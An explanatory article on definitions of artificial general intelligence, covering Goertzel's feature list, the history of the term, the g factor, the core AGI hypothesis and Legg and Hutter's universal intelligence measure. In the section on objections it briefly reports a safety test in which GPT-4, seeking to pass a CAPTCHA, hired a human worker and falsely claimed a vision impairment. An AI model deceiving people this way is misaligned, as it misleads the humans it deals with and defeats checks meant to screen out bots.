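# Definitions of human-level general intelligence: Goertzel's list of characteristics and the disputes over its criteria

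## Where the term came from and what it was meant to exclude

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system whose abilities extend beyond any fixed set of tasks. Researchers agree on little else about its definition. Some define it by comparison with people, some by the paid work a machine could take over, some by a formula for performance across many environments, and some by a list of mental abilities. Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who did most to spread the term, set out an influential list of criteria in a 2014 survey. Several of them had already appeared in a book he co-edited in the 2000s, and they are easier to understand in light of what the book's editors were arguing against.

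### Narrow AI and the field's original aim

In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5. According to KubeDojo's online history *Deep Blue*, IBM's engineers had put the rules for generating and evaluating chess moves into custom chips. Deep Blue could not have played draughts or diagnosed an illness until someone reprogrammed it and probably rebuilt much of it. Even at chess, it "couldn't adapt to a new strategy on the fly", according to the history-of-science magazine Distillations.

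Researchers call a system narrow AI if it performs well in one kind of task but needs humans to redesign it before it can do another. The label need not be a criticism, because specializing can make a system better at its task. Peter Voss, in *Essentials of general intelligence* (2002), wrote that, all other things being equal, Deep Blue would not have become chess champion if its designers had also wanted it to learn language, direct air traffic and make medical diagnoses.

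The historian Thomas Haigh explains in Live Science's *What Is Intelligence?* that mathematicians and programmers in the 1950s tended to be good at chess and saw it as a test of intelligence. By the 1970s, he adds, it was clear that the techniques that made chess programs stronger had nothing to do with general intelligence.

The founders of the field wanted general intelligence. John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955 for machines that would think, learn and reason as people do, and he hoped to see them within months, according to Voss and Jovanović (2023), *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*. A well-known attempt, the General Problem Solver, broke a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until simple rules of thumb could deal with each. It solved puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi but learned nothing from them, so Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*,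 decline to call such problems general. Most of the field moved to special-purpose solutions in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the original problem had proved so hard, according to the AI researcher Pei Wang's online introduction, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007). By 2000 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders, was complaining of "collections of dumb specialists in small domains", a remark Goertzel and Pennachin quote at the head of their preface.

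Goertzel and Pennachin also question the assumption behind much narrow AI work that solutions to separate problems would eventually add up to a mind. They grant that this is true to some extent, but they hold that the best way to build one mental ability in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it inside an integrated system. Voss and Jovanović object that when a programmer works out how to reach a particular goal and codes the method, most of the intelligence is the programmer's, and the machine has little of its own for adapting to changed circumstances.

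Large language models complicate the first of these arguments. Developers train them on one specific task, predicting the next word of a text, but the models can do many other things. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, interviewed by Musser (2026) in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, thinks this task is special because doing it well requires considerable knowledge of the world. If so, a narrow training goal can produce broad abilities in a way the 2007 editors did not foresee, though they allowed that AGI might arrive "by methods totally unrelated to those described here".

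### Who coined the term

The earliest known use is in a paper about arms races. Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), written at the University of Maryland, warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could each destabilise a military balance. Gubrud defined advanced artificial general intelligence as AI that would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", would gather general knowledge and reason with it, and could stand in for a human mind at nearly any stage of industrial or military operations. The test was replacement. Such a machine could run a mine, pilot an aircraft or plan a battle; it did not have to resemble the brain, and it did not have to be conscious. (The wording that Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, quote from Gubrud lacks the words "industrial or military", which makes it sound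 a good deal more civilian than it was.)

Gubrud's use of the phrase did not catch on, and the people who popularized it came up with it independently. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were collecting chapters for a book with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title was too provocative, since narrow AI is also real AI, so he emailed friends for suggestions.

Accounts differ on who coined the term and when. In his 2011 blog post *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel dates the exchange to "2002 or so" and credits Shane Legg, a researcher who had worked for him. Burnell and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that includes Legg, also credit Legg but date the term to 2001. Voss and Jovanović say that three of the book's authors, Goertzel, Legg and Voss, coined it together in 2002.

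Voss's chapter went online on 22 August 2002, with "AGI" in its title and an announcement of a forthcoming book called *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. The phrase was therefore in use as a subtitle by that summer, which fits either year. The finished book has chapters by Goertzel and Voss but none by Legg, so the story of a suggestion by email seems more likely, though Voss could still have taken part in a discussion.

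Goertzel was lukewarm about the suggestion because it lacked "a certain pizazz", he said in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The alternatives had worse faults. The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil was using "strong AI" for much the same idea, but that term implied existing systems were weak, which Goertzel found needlessly insulting when Deep Blue played chess so strongly. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" in John Searle's sense, for a claim about whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one, which a builder of AGI didn't need to settle.

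### The g factor

The new name also appealed because it echoed psychology. If a large group of people take a vocabulary test, an arithmetic test and a test of rotating shapes in the mind, those who do well on one tend to do better than average on the others, though the correlations are far from perfect. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single factor, g for "general", explains these correlations, and psychologists use IQ tests to estimate a person's g.

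Both Goertzel and Wang name the g factor as a source of the term AGI, but the link is loose. The g factor describes how people differ from one another, not how many kinds of thing any one of them can do. Abilities that go together in people also need not go together in machines. A person who multiplies ten-digit numbers in their head is probably good at other things too, while a pocket calculator is not. Goertzel and Pennachin call the measure controversial and mention it alongside Howard Gardner's theory that human intelligence divides into largely separate kinds, including linguistic, musical, spatial and interpersonal.

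### The 2007 definition

Springer's copyright page dates the book to 2007, although Goertzel remembers 2005 and Wang 2006. A community had already begun to form. Wang reports that about 40 researchers attended a first AGI workshop in 2006. An annual conference followed in 2008 and a journal in 2009, along with a society to run them. The participants did not agree on what AGI was, but they agreed that intelligence deserved study as a whole. Many of them regarded AGI as the original AI, renamed because other people had taken over the old name. Goertzel told Musser that anyone who talked about building real thinking machines in the 1990s got a reputation as "a nutcase", so the term also helped such people find each other.

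In the preface, Goertzel and Pennachin give what they call a loose definition of AGI. It covers "AI systems that possess a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", can "solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts", and can learn to solve new problems that they did not know about when they were created.

The editors then exclude two kinds of work. The first is narrow AI, programs for "playing chess, diagnosing diseases, driving cars and so forth", which they estimated made up most of the field. The second is purely theoretical work on the nature of intelligence that gives no technical details of how to build it. They admit that they did not apply the second exclusion strictly. They included some highly theoretical chapters because they expected such theory to lead to practical designs. One was Marcus Hutter's chapter on AIXI, a mathematical description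 of an ideal agent that may need infinite memory and an infinitely fast processor.

Breadth and learning to solve new problems directly address the complaint about Deep Blue, but self-understanding and self-control do not obviously do so. One can imagine a program that solves all sorts of problems without understanding its own workings, and the preface does not argue that this is impossible. The editors' introduction goes further, describing a program with "its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions".

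Goertzel and Pennachin's own project may explain some of this. They were the chief architects of the Novamente AI Engine, which Goertzel's company Novamente LLC was developing for commercial use. They tried to make ideas from logic-based AI, probability theory, evolutionary computing and other schools work on one shared representation of knowledge. They reported that connecting ready-made modules did not work because the schools differ too much, and that most of the ideas had to be "reinvented". Their plans for Novamente also included adaptive self-modification. A system that is to rewrite parts of itself has a practical need for some understanding and control of itself, but other general intelligences may not.

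### General, human-level and human-like

People often mix up three ideas when they talk about AGI, and much of the later dispute comes from switching between them. "General" refers to how many kinds of task and circumstance a system can handle. "Human-level" compares how well it performs with how well people do. "Human-like" describes a system whose inner workings are somewhat like a person's.

A system can have human-level ability, generality or human-likeness without having the other two. A pocket calculator is far above human level at arithmetic but has no generality. In Agüera y Arcas's view, the first large language models were general but barely articulate. ACT-R, a software framework that psychologists use to simulate human thinking, is human-like by design, and Goertzel and Pennachin consider it an excellent model of human performance on relatively narrow and simple tasks. AIXI is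 fully general in the mathematical sense but does not resemble a human.

The 2007 editors chose "general" over "human-level". They argued that people are good at some things and poor at others, so it is hard to say what the human level is for a machine built very differently. Goertzel still holds this view, and told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". But Wang notes that many people now take "general" to mean able to solve every problem humans can solve, which makes humans the standard again. Agüera y Arcas finds that others use AGI to mean something well above human ability, or are really asking whether the machine is conscious.

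An older disagreement concerns human likeness. Goertzel and Pennachin write that "intelligence" is about "what, not how", meaning that a system should be judged by what it achieves and not by its internals. They use the example of the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a person in written conversation. They regard passing as sufficient for general intelligence but not necessary, since a program without a body can hardly be expected to chat convincingly about having the flu, just as people would fail to imitate a pocket calculator. Burnell and colleagues (2026) take the same position. Wang disagrees, and defines an intelligent system as one that adapts despite having too little knowledge and too few resources. By this definition AIXI, which has unlimited computing power, is not intelligent however well it performs. Goertzel and Pennachin find that conclusion unintuitive, and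 suggest that Wang has defined a separate quality, which they call efficient intelligence. They concede that "what" may turn out to imply "how" if every sufficiently intelligent system needs certain internal structures, a question that neither psychology nor AI could settle in 2007.

### Goal, context, generalisation and transfer

The definitions rely on four ordinary words. A goal is a result that a system acts to bring about, such as checkmate or a correct diagnosis. Designers may build the goal in, a user may supply it, or the system may set it for itself. A context, or environment, is the set of circumstances in which the system pursues the goal, including what it can observe and do. The 2007 book repeats an earlier definition by Goertzel that combines the two ideas, in which intelligence is "the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments". The editors admit that this is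 subjective, because somebody has to decide what counts as complex. They suggest that our world might look as predictable to a creature that lived in ten dimensions as a chessboard does to us.

Generalisation means performing well in situations that differ from those a system's makers built or trained it for. It comes in degrees, and narrow systems manage some of it. A chess program, for example, finds good moves in positions that nobody has played before. Goertzel and Pennachin quote an engineering textbook that calls a machine intelligent if, after training, it acts correctly on new data "within the same context". They thought that AI programs of their time already met this standard, and that it was too weak because the difficulty lies in performing well outside that context.

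Transfer is the use of what a system learned in one task or context to learn or perform another. A chess player who takes up draughts already knows how to look several moves ahead and will usually improve faster than a beginner. To test for transfer, a researcher needs a second task and a comparison with a learner who has not learned the first. Counting the tasks a system can perform does not test for transfer, because a telephone could hold a chess program, a translator, a calculator and hundreds of other programs without any of them making another one better. Voss had this in mind in 2002 when he wrote that the mark of a generally intelligent system is the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them appropriately, however few it has to begin with.

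## Goertzel's 2014 feature list, item by item

In December 2014 Goertzel published a survey, *Artificial General Intelligence: Concept, State of the Art, and Future Prospects*, which reviewed several ways of defining general intelligence and listed points on which he thought AI researchers broadly agreed. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023) restates the list with eight items, in a chapter partly adapted from an encyclopedia article he wrote in 2015. The wording seems to have changed little, at least at the start of the list, because the two items that *The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) quotes from the 2014 survey are identical in the 2023 version.

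Goertzel does not sort the items by kind, but three are requirements, two are limits, and the rest are mainly observations about humans. In the 2023 version, the items amount to the following.

| Item | Kind of statement |
|---|---|
| A general intelligence can achieve varied goals and carry out varied tasks in varied contexts | Requirement |
| It can handle problems and situations quite unlike those its creators anticipated | Requirement |
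| It generalises well from what it has learned, and so transfers knowledge between problems or contexts | Requirement |
| Unlimited generality is probably impossible with realistic resources | Limit |
| Any real system learns some kinds of thing far more efficiently than others, and is unacceptably slow at some | Limit |
| Humans are more general than existing AI programs, and apparently more general than other animals | Observation |
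| General intelligence typically goes with eighteen or so traits, such as reasoning, creativity and planning | Observation |
| Humans are probably not at the maximum, even for the goals and surroundings they evolved for | Observation |

Self-understanding and self-control, which Goertzel and Pennachin put first in their 2007 definition, appear in a separate, longer list of human competencies rather than among the eight features.

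### The three requirements

A general intelligence needs breadth, which is hard to count. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that generality concerns the types of problem a system can solve and not just the number of problems, since a pocket calculator can solve an almost infinite number of problems of the same type. That is surely right, but it is unclear what counts as a type. A researcher could count chess and draughts as two types of problem or as one, the search for a winning move. Goertzel's item gives no rule for counting types, which is one reason he and others have proposed formal measures of breadth.

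Whether a system meets the requirement about unforeseen situations depends on who does the adapting. Goertzel writes that people typically have to reconfigure a narrow system after even a small change, whereas humans adapt by themselves. If a warehouse robot stops when somebody moves the shelves, and works again only after an engineer updates its map, the engineer has done the adapting. A robot that worked out the new layout for itself would come closer to meeting the requirement, provided its makers had not planned for moving shelves.

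In the short definition of AGI before the list, Goertzel extends the transfer requirement to contexts "qualitatively very different" from any the system has seen. The definition also includes the ability to interpret a task flexibly in light of the wider world, which is missing from the eight items. For example, a guest who offers to clear the table will usually leave a half-finished jigsaw where it is.

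### Whether a system can meet one requirement and fail another

A hotel robot could achieve many goals in many places with 400 routines, each of which a programmer wrote separately, for folding towels, booking taxis, mixing drinks and so on. But its makers would have anticipated all of those goals and places, and mixing drinks would not make it any better at folding towels.

Calderonio describes a nearly opposite case in a thought experiment about responsibility. The robots in a fully automatic car factory find that a part is missing, and instead of halting, they change the car's design and make a substitute from parts they already have. Suppose they try combinations until one passes inspection and keep no record of what worked. The factory has then handled a situation nobody planned for, but it still makes only cars, and it will have to start from scratch when the next part goes missing.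 Transfer can also occur alone. A developer might train a program on chess so that it will learn draughts faster. This program would transfer knowledge but have little breadth and meet nothing unexpected.

In practice, limited resources connect the requirements more closely than these examples suggest. Nobody can write a routine for everything people do, so a system with anything like human breadth will run into situations its makers did not foresee. If it had to learn each of them from nothing, it would be too slow to be much use, though a system with unlimited time and attempts could manage without applying what it had learned elsewhere.

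### The limits, and the comparison with humans

Goertzel and Monroe (2017) argue for limits on generality in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*. They assert, without proving it, that any system with finite resources will be better at some things than others. If current physics is roughly right, they argue, every real system has finite resources, because quantum theory and relativity limit how much information it can process in a given space and time with a given amount of energy. They conclude that a totally general intelligence is a fiction, "though perhaps a useful mathematical fiction".

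Goertzel and Monroe also think a system's strengths depend on the environment it developed in. To do well in a complex environment with limited resources, a system needs internal processes whose large-scale patterns resemble the environment's. On their account, human intelligence evolved largely because people had to deal with one another in surroundings they could all see and move around in. As a result, people are good at remembering events and handling objects, but most are poor at factoring large numbers.

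If every real system is hopelessly slow at learning something, no system can achieve every goal in every context, so a system can meet the requirements only to some degree. Goertzel accepts this and writes that real systems may show "varying degrees of limited generality".

The observations about humans are less straightforward because ranking people above programs and other animals requires some common scale of generality. Yet Goertzel also says that animal psychology offers no clear way to compare species, or even to decide whether cats or dogs are smarter. The ranking may still be safe where the gap is very large, since even without an exact scale, a person can clearly take up more kinds of task than a cat. A close comparison between a person and a capable AI system would require an exact scale.

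The traits are an odd mixture. They include generalisation and achieving goals, which are already among the requirements, and self-preservation, which bacteria also have. Goertzel only calls the traits "typically associated" with general intelligence, so a system could presumably lack one and still qualify. He gives no argument in the list for the claim that humans fall short of maximum generality. If the claim is true, the human level is a point along the scale of generality, and a machine could pass it.

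### The core AGI hypothesis

In 2014 Goertzel also gave the name "core AGI hypothesis" to an idea that he and others had discussed for years. It states that creating and studying artificial intelligences with broad scope (roughly human or greater) and strong generalisation is "at bottom qualitatively different" from creating and studying ones with much narrower scope and weaker generalisation. This implies that a team improving narrow systems will not arrive at a general one without fundamentally changing its approach. According to Goertzel, most researchers around the AGI conferences have worked from some version of this assumption, while many people who became enthusiastic about AGI after the successes of deep neural networks expect to get there step by step.

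One argument for the hypothesis comes from what Goertzel calls cognitive synergy. A reasoning process often gets stuck because the number of possibilities it has to consider grows too quickly. In a synergetic system, other processes can then help. A person stuck on a proof, for instance, may remember a similar problem and see which line to try. Goertzel and Monroe add that ten processes may work together very well even though no five of them do. If that is true of general intelligence, a team could build half of a generally intelligent system and see hardly any benefit, and progress on separate parts would be a poor guide to progress on the whole. This argument is theoretical and does not show that general intelligence has to work this way.

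The hypothesis would be in doubt if people found that gradual improvements could make narrow methods general. Game-playing programs offer a modest example. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts Deep Blue's methods, which were useless outside chess, with those behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. A variant of the AlphaGo algorithm went on to break records in chess and also did very well at Atari video games. It still could not do everyday tasks such as buying milk from a shop, but it was more general than Deep Blue.

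The hypothesis is consistent with the fact that generality comes in degrees. A footbridge and a mile-long bridge differ by degrees in length, but engineers have to build them in different ways. A continuous path from narrow to general that never required a new kind of design would count against the hypothesis.

Evidence that human intelligence is a collection of narrow abilities would also count against the hypothesis. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) reports a talk from that year in which Goertzel said he had understood why some researchers began to suspect that human-level AGI was "just a grab bag of narrow tricks" for tasks that had mattered in human evolution. If they were right, enough narrow programs would eventually add up to a mind, an assumption that Goertzel and Pennachin questioned in 2007.

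Goertzel's wording makes the hypothesis hard to test, because he does not specify how broad "sufficiently broad" is or which changes in design are qualitative. When a system built by familiar methods does well at a wide range of tasks, a defender of the hypothesis can answer that it is still narrow, as Goertzel did in 2023 when he classed language models as "closed-scope" AI. A defender could also answer that the familiar methods were different in kind from narrow AI all along. For a fair test, both sides would have to agree on the required breadth, and on what counts as a new kind of design, before anyone built the system.

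### Whether the g factor supports the hypothesis

The g factor might support the hypothesis if a single general ability lay behind all of people's mental skills. Building a general intelligence would then mean building that ability, and work on separate skills might never produce it. However, *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?* (Serpico and Frixione, 2018) concludes that AGI researchers cannot safely rely on g.

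Serpico and Frixione distinguish two meanings of g. Psychometric g is the statistical factor behind people's correlated test scores, and it explains about 40 percent of the variance in them. Serpico and Frixione accept that the correlations are real, but this g describes a population and can't be found in an individual. Neurocognitive g, the kind an engineer would need to copy, would be a general-purpose mechanism in the brain. Researchers have tried to identify it with processing speed, working memory, brain size and the rate at which the brain uses glucose, but the associations are often weak and hard to replicate.

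The correlations can also arise without any such mechanism. Serpico and Frixione describe a model by Van der Maas and colleagues in which separate mental processes help one another develop. For example, a child with a good memory might learn words faster and then find arithmetic explanations easier to follow. The child's scores on all three would rise together, although no single ability caused them to.

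Serpico and Frixione's warning applies mainly to projects that try to reproduce how the human mind works. A team that only wants a machine to perform like a person can ignore it. Serpico and Frixione also doubt Wang's proposal for a general-purpose core that runs specialised programs. This doubt seems weaker the less Wang is copying the brain, because a machine could have a single general mechanism even if people do not.

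The hypothesis could be true even if there is no general factor of intelligence (g). Serpico and Frixione think that intelligence emerges from the interaction of many distinct processes, and Goertzel's argument from cognitive synergy starts from a similar view. Combining these processes could still be a different kind of work from building each one.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for a g factor among AI models, treating 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 as the test-takers and 14 standard benchmarks as the tests. For the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, a single component accounted for 90 percent of the variance. Krakauer gives a figure of 40 to 60 percent for human tests.

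On four benchmarks, the common factor accounted for 92 percent of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 percent among those from September 2024 onwards, when developers began releasing models that work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that a second factor had appeared, separating deep search for a solution from broad recall.

The evidence for the change is thin, because the most recent group contains only four models, and Krakauer says the sample is too small to confirm a second factor. The 90 percent figure is also hard to interpret, because later models were better than early ones at everything, which produces strong correlations whatever the models have in common. Developers also train their models on overlapping text and try to do well on known benchmarks.

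A strong common factor means that models which beat others on one test tend to beat them on the rest. Programs that could only spell and do arithmetic might show the same pattern, so even much better data of this sort would not establish whether a model meets Goertzel's requirements.

### The approaches to definition

Goertzel presents the list as common ground between approaches that define intelligence differently. One of these, the pragmatic approach, judges a system by its usefulness. Nils Nilsson, an early leader of the field, held that AI would reach human level when machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay. He wanted researchers to work towards this by building one system that could learn thousands of jobs, rather than a special program for each.

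The psychological approach looks for the abilities underlying such practical skills. Examples include Spearman's single general factor and Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences, which has nine kinds in the version Goertzel cites. The mathematical approach defines intelligence without reference to people. Its best-known form, by Legg and Hutter, scores an agent by the average reward it would earn across all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. The approach Goertzel calls adaptationist is Wang's, which defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources and counts a system as more general if it can adapt to a wider class of environments.

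The 2014 survey also covers an embodied approach, which ties intelligence to a body acting in the physical world. Goertzel's fifth approach in the 2023 version is system-theoretic, based on David Weinbaum's idea of open-ended intelligence. In this approach, intelligence is roughly a system's ability to keep existing as an individual while developing beyond what it currently is, in unpredictable situations and with limited resources.

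These approaches weight the items on the list differently. A strict pragmatist does not need to care about transfer as long as the system does its jobs. Legg and Hutter's measure rewards breadth regardless of how much computing power the agent uses, while Wang includes limited resources in the definition. The list is therefore easier to agree on than any of the approaches, partly because it does not rank its items.

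### Objections to the list, and replies

Goertzel's list sets no threshold, a common complaint about definitions of this kind. It does not specify how many goals make "a variety", or how good is "good at generalizing". Calderonio's reading of a well-known test of the language model GPT-4 shows how much this leaves to interpretation. Testers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research organisation, had the model try to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. They suggested that it hire a human worker online. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the testers prompted the model to reason about its answer, and it claimed to have a vision impairment. Calderonio takes this improvised excuse as a sign of generality, because the model transferred knowledge across domains. Someone who expected transfer to mean learning a new skill faster would not be persuaded,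 and the list gives no way to decide between the two readings.

Other authors have tried to set levels of generality. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), which cites Goertzel's survey, grades agents by generality. Its lowest grade is for an agent that has mastered one speciality, such as a single game, but cannot transfer that ability even to a closely related one. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) sets a single high bar, counting a system as an AGI if it adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. This criterion is clearer than Goertzel's "a variety of goals", though someone still has to decide how generally a human scientist adapts.

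Goertzel could reply that a threshold for general intelligence would be arbitrary if generality comes in degrees, and that tests can show whether a machine has reached the human level. In the abstract of the 2014 survey, he suggests that such tests may be fairly straightforward, and mentions the Turing test and a robot that can graduate from school or university. He considers partial progress much harder to measure. The reply is reasonable for researchers deciding what to work on, but less helpful to anyone judging a system that meets the requirements in some respects but not others.

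The list also describes general intelligence without defining it. Goertzel admits this and compares it to biology, where researchers study viruses and build synthetic organisms without an agreed definition of life. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) makes a similar argument using numbers and self-driving cars, which people worked on before defining them precisely.

The comparison with biology is only partly convincing, because biologists can explain how a virus reproduces whether or not they call it alive. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* argues that AI researchers have many definitions of general intelligence but no plausible theory of it. Without a theory, they have less to rely on when the definitions conflict.

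Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, think a purely technical definition is impossible. They argue that calling behaviour intelligent is partly a way of approving of it, so anyone who defines AGI has to make choices about what is worth doing. They point out that some definitions count only economically valuable work, and that some leave out physical tasks while others would require a machine to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Goertzel's phrase "a variety of goals" leaves these choices to whoever applies it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not regard such choices as a flaw, but they want people to make them openly and to include more than AI researchers and companies.

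Goertzel himself has raised the most basic doubts about the term "artificial general intelligence". In his 2017 paper with Monroe, which refers back to his 2015 book, he finds all three words somewhat problematic. "Artificial" will become less clear as people combine living tissue with machines and machines modify themselves. "General" is fuzzy, because people are much cleverer in three-dimensional space than they would be in seventeen dimensions. "Intelligence", understood as solving problems and achieving goals, arguably covers only part of what is interesting about humans, dolphins or crows. Goertzel and Monroe still defend the term as useful to researchers, because it draws attention to systems that can generalise and do many kinds of task.

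The most fundamental doubt is about goals, because they are the subject of the first item on the list. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, observe that Goertzel's older definition, based on complex goals, essentially agrees with Legg and Hutter's, since both measure success at reaching goals. Their alternative emphasizes how a system changes. In the 2017 paper, Goertzel and Monroe describe a related view, in which the crux of intelligence is a system's ability to modify itself so that it understands the world in new ways and acquires new goals. On this view, a system that could achieve every goal people gave it but never developed one of its own would lack something essential. Goertzel said in his 2023 talk that he found Weinbaum's conception "quite satisfying", though not fully rigorous.

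## Many goals in many contexts: how breadth is measured

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) measures breadth, Goertzel's first requirement, without counting types of task. It scores an agent in every possible environment, gives each environment a weight, and adds up the weighted scores. Goertzel later adapted this formula.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected more than 70 existing definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), few definitions have come closer to general agreement. Their formula translates this definition part by part.

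### Agents, environments and rewards

In the model, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment supplies an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up in a toss of two 50-cent coins, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head. If the coins are heavily biased, a good player will eventually notice and change the guess.

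Legg and Hutter set the agent's goal through rewards, as animal trainers do, because they wanted a measure that would also work for agents that have no language and so can't follow instructions. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as it can, but what earns a reward differs from one environment to the next.

The agent, π, is a rule that assigns a probability to each action based on everything that has happened so far. The environment, μ, is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment over an unlimited future.

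An endless series of rewards might add up to infinity, so Legg and Hutter allow only environments in which the total can never exceed 1. Each environment's rewards must therefore also reflect how much early rewards count relative to late ones, and this weighting can determine which agent is better. For example, one agent might quickly find a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the first agent is ahead by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns it is behind by about 900 to 936.

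### Why simpler environments count more

Legg and Hutter define "a wide range of environments" as the set E of all environments that a computer program could simulate, including ones that involve chance. They argue that this leaves out little of practical importance, since all known laws of physics can be computed.

The environments cannot all have the same weight, because the set is infinite and equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter set the weights using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 for the fifth, which would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

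They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A typical random string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself. The weight of an environment is 2^(−K(μ)), which is also the chance of producing its shortest program by tossing a coin for each bit. Every extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million.

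The complete formula for universal intelligence, written with the Greek capital upsilon, is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

In words, it is the reward an agent can expect in each computable environment, multiplied by that environment's weight and added up.

A complex environment can be easy. For example, it might produce an endless, intricate light show but pay the full reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because they want to favour agents that try simple explanations first, even though such agents will sometimes fail. They imagine a stranger who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each one. By the thirteenth round, every "yes" has earned the note, so "yes" is the intelligent answer, even if the stranger secretly plans to shoot anyone who gives it then.

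Deep Blue scores badly on this measure. Chess has a small weight because describing it takes a fairly long program, and Deep Blue earns little reward anywhere else. A very basic learner, which keeps a table of the actions that brought the most reward after each observation, scores higher. Legg and Hutter then improve this learner in stages, and its score rises each time. They first give it a longer memory, so that it can succeed where the reward comes only from alternating between two actions, and then some foresight, so that it will climb a playground slide to ride down it.

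Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, is at the top of the scale. Legg and Hutter do not know where people would rank. Because much of the brain is specialised for human senses, they allow that a person might not score high compared with some learning programs.

### Why nobody can compute the sum

The main obstacle is K, because a researcher can be sure of having found the shortest program for an environment only by ruling out every shorter one. Some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all the programs that never stop. A researcher who finds a program for the environment therefore knows that K is at most that program's length, but in general cannot know whether K is smaller. The sum also has infinitely many terms, each covering an unlimited future.

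Legg and Hutter reply that they were offering a definition, not a test. They compare it to the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one without any significant regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, but statisticians can check for many, and redefining "random" as "passes our current tests" would include non-random sequences built to pass those tests.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the definition into a practical test by drawing environment programs at random from a simple programming language. Because the sample is finite, the test can only estimate the score. The theory is still used as an idealisation. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, describes machine intelligence as a continuum with "Universal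 AI" at its far end.

### Goertzel's pragmatic measures

In *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2010) kept the weighted sum but changed the weights to allow for the specialisation of real systems. He also separated goals from environments. A goal, g, is a function that assigns a reward to each course of events, so the same environment, such as a kitchen, can be paired with different goals, such as baking bread or washing up.

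Pragmatic general intelligence is:

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(g, μ, T) × V(π, μ, g, T), summed over environments, goals and periods of time

Here ν(μ) is the weight of the environment μ, and γ(g, μ) is the weight of the goal g in that environment. Washing up would have a high weight in a kitchen and a low one on a football pitch. The factor τ is 1 if the period T is a sensible length for judging the goal, and 0 otherwise. An afternoon, for example, is long enough to judge a loaf of bread but not an orchard. V is the agent's expected reward for that goal in that environment during that period.

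The formula doesn't specify the weights, so whoever applies it has to choose them based on some view of which goals and environments matter in practice. Weighting each environment μ by 2^(−K(μ)) would reproduce much of Legg and Hutter's measure.

Efficient pragmatic general intelligence also accounts for computation. If an agent uses Q units of computing resources to pursue a goal, Goertzel divides its reward for that goal by Q before adding it to the sum. When the amount varies between attempts, he averages over the possible amounts, weighted by probability.

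Legg and Hutter had already rejected this step. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. They do regard efficiency as an important aim for engineers, and their own measure is sensitive to another kind of it, since an agent that needs less experience to learn will miss fewer rewards. (François Chollet later built a definition, skill-acquisition efficiency, around a similar idea.)

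Neither of Goertzel's sums separates an agent that is fairly good at everything from one that is superb at a few heavily weighted things. For that he proposed a measure of intellectual breadth. It starts from the agent's weighted and efficiency-adjusted score in each context, by which Goertzel means a combination of environment, goal and period. Dividing each score by the total gives a set of shares, p, that add up to 1. Breadth is the entropy of these shares:

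H = −Σ p × log₂ p

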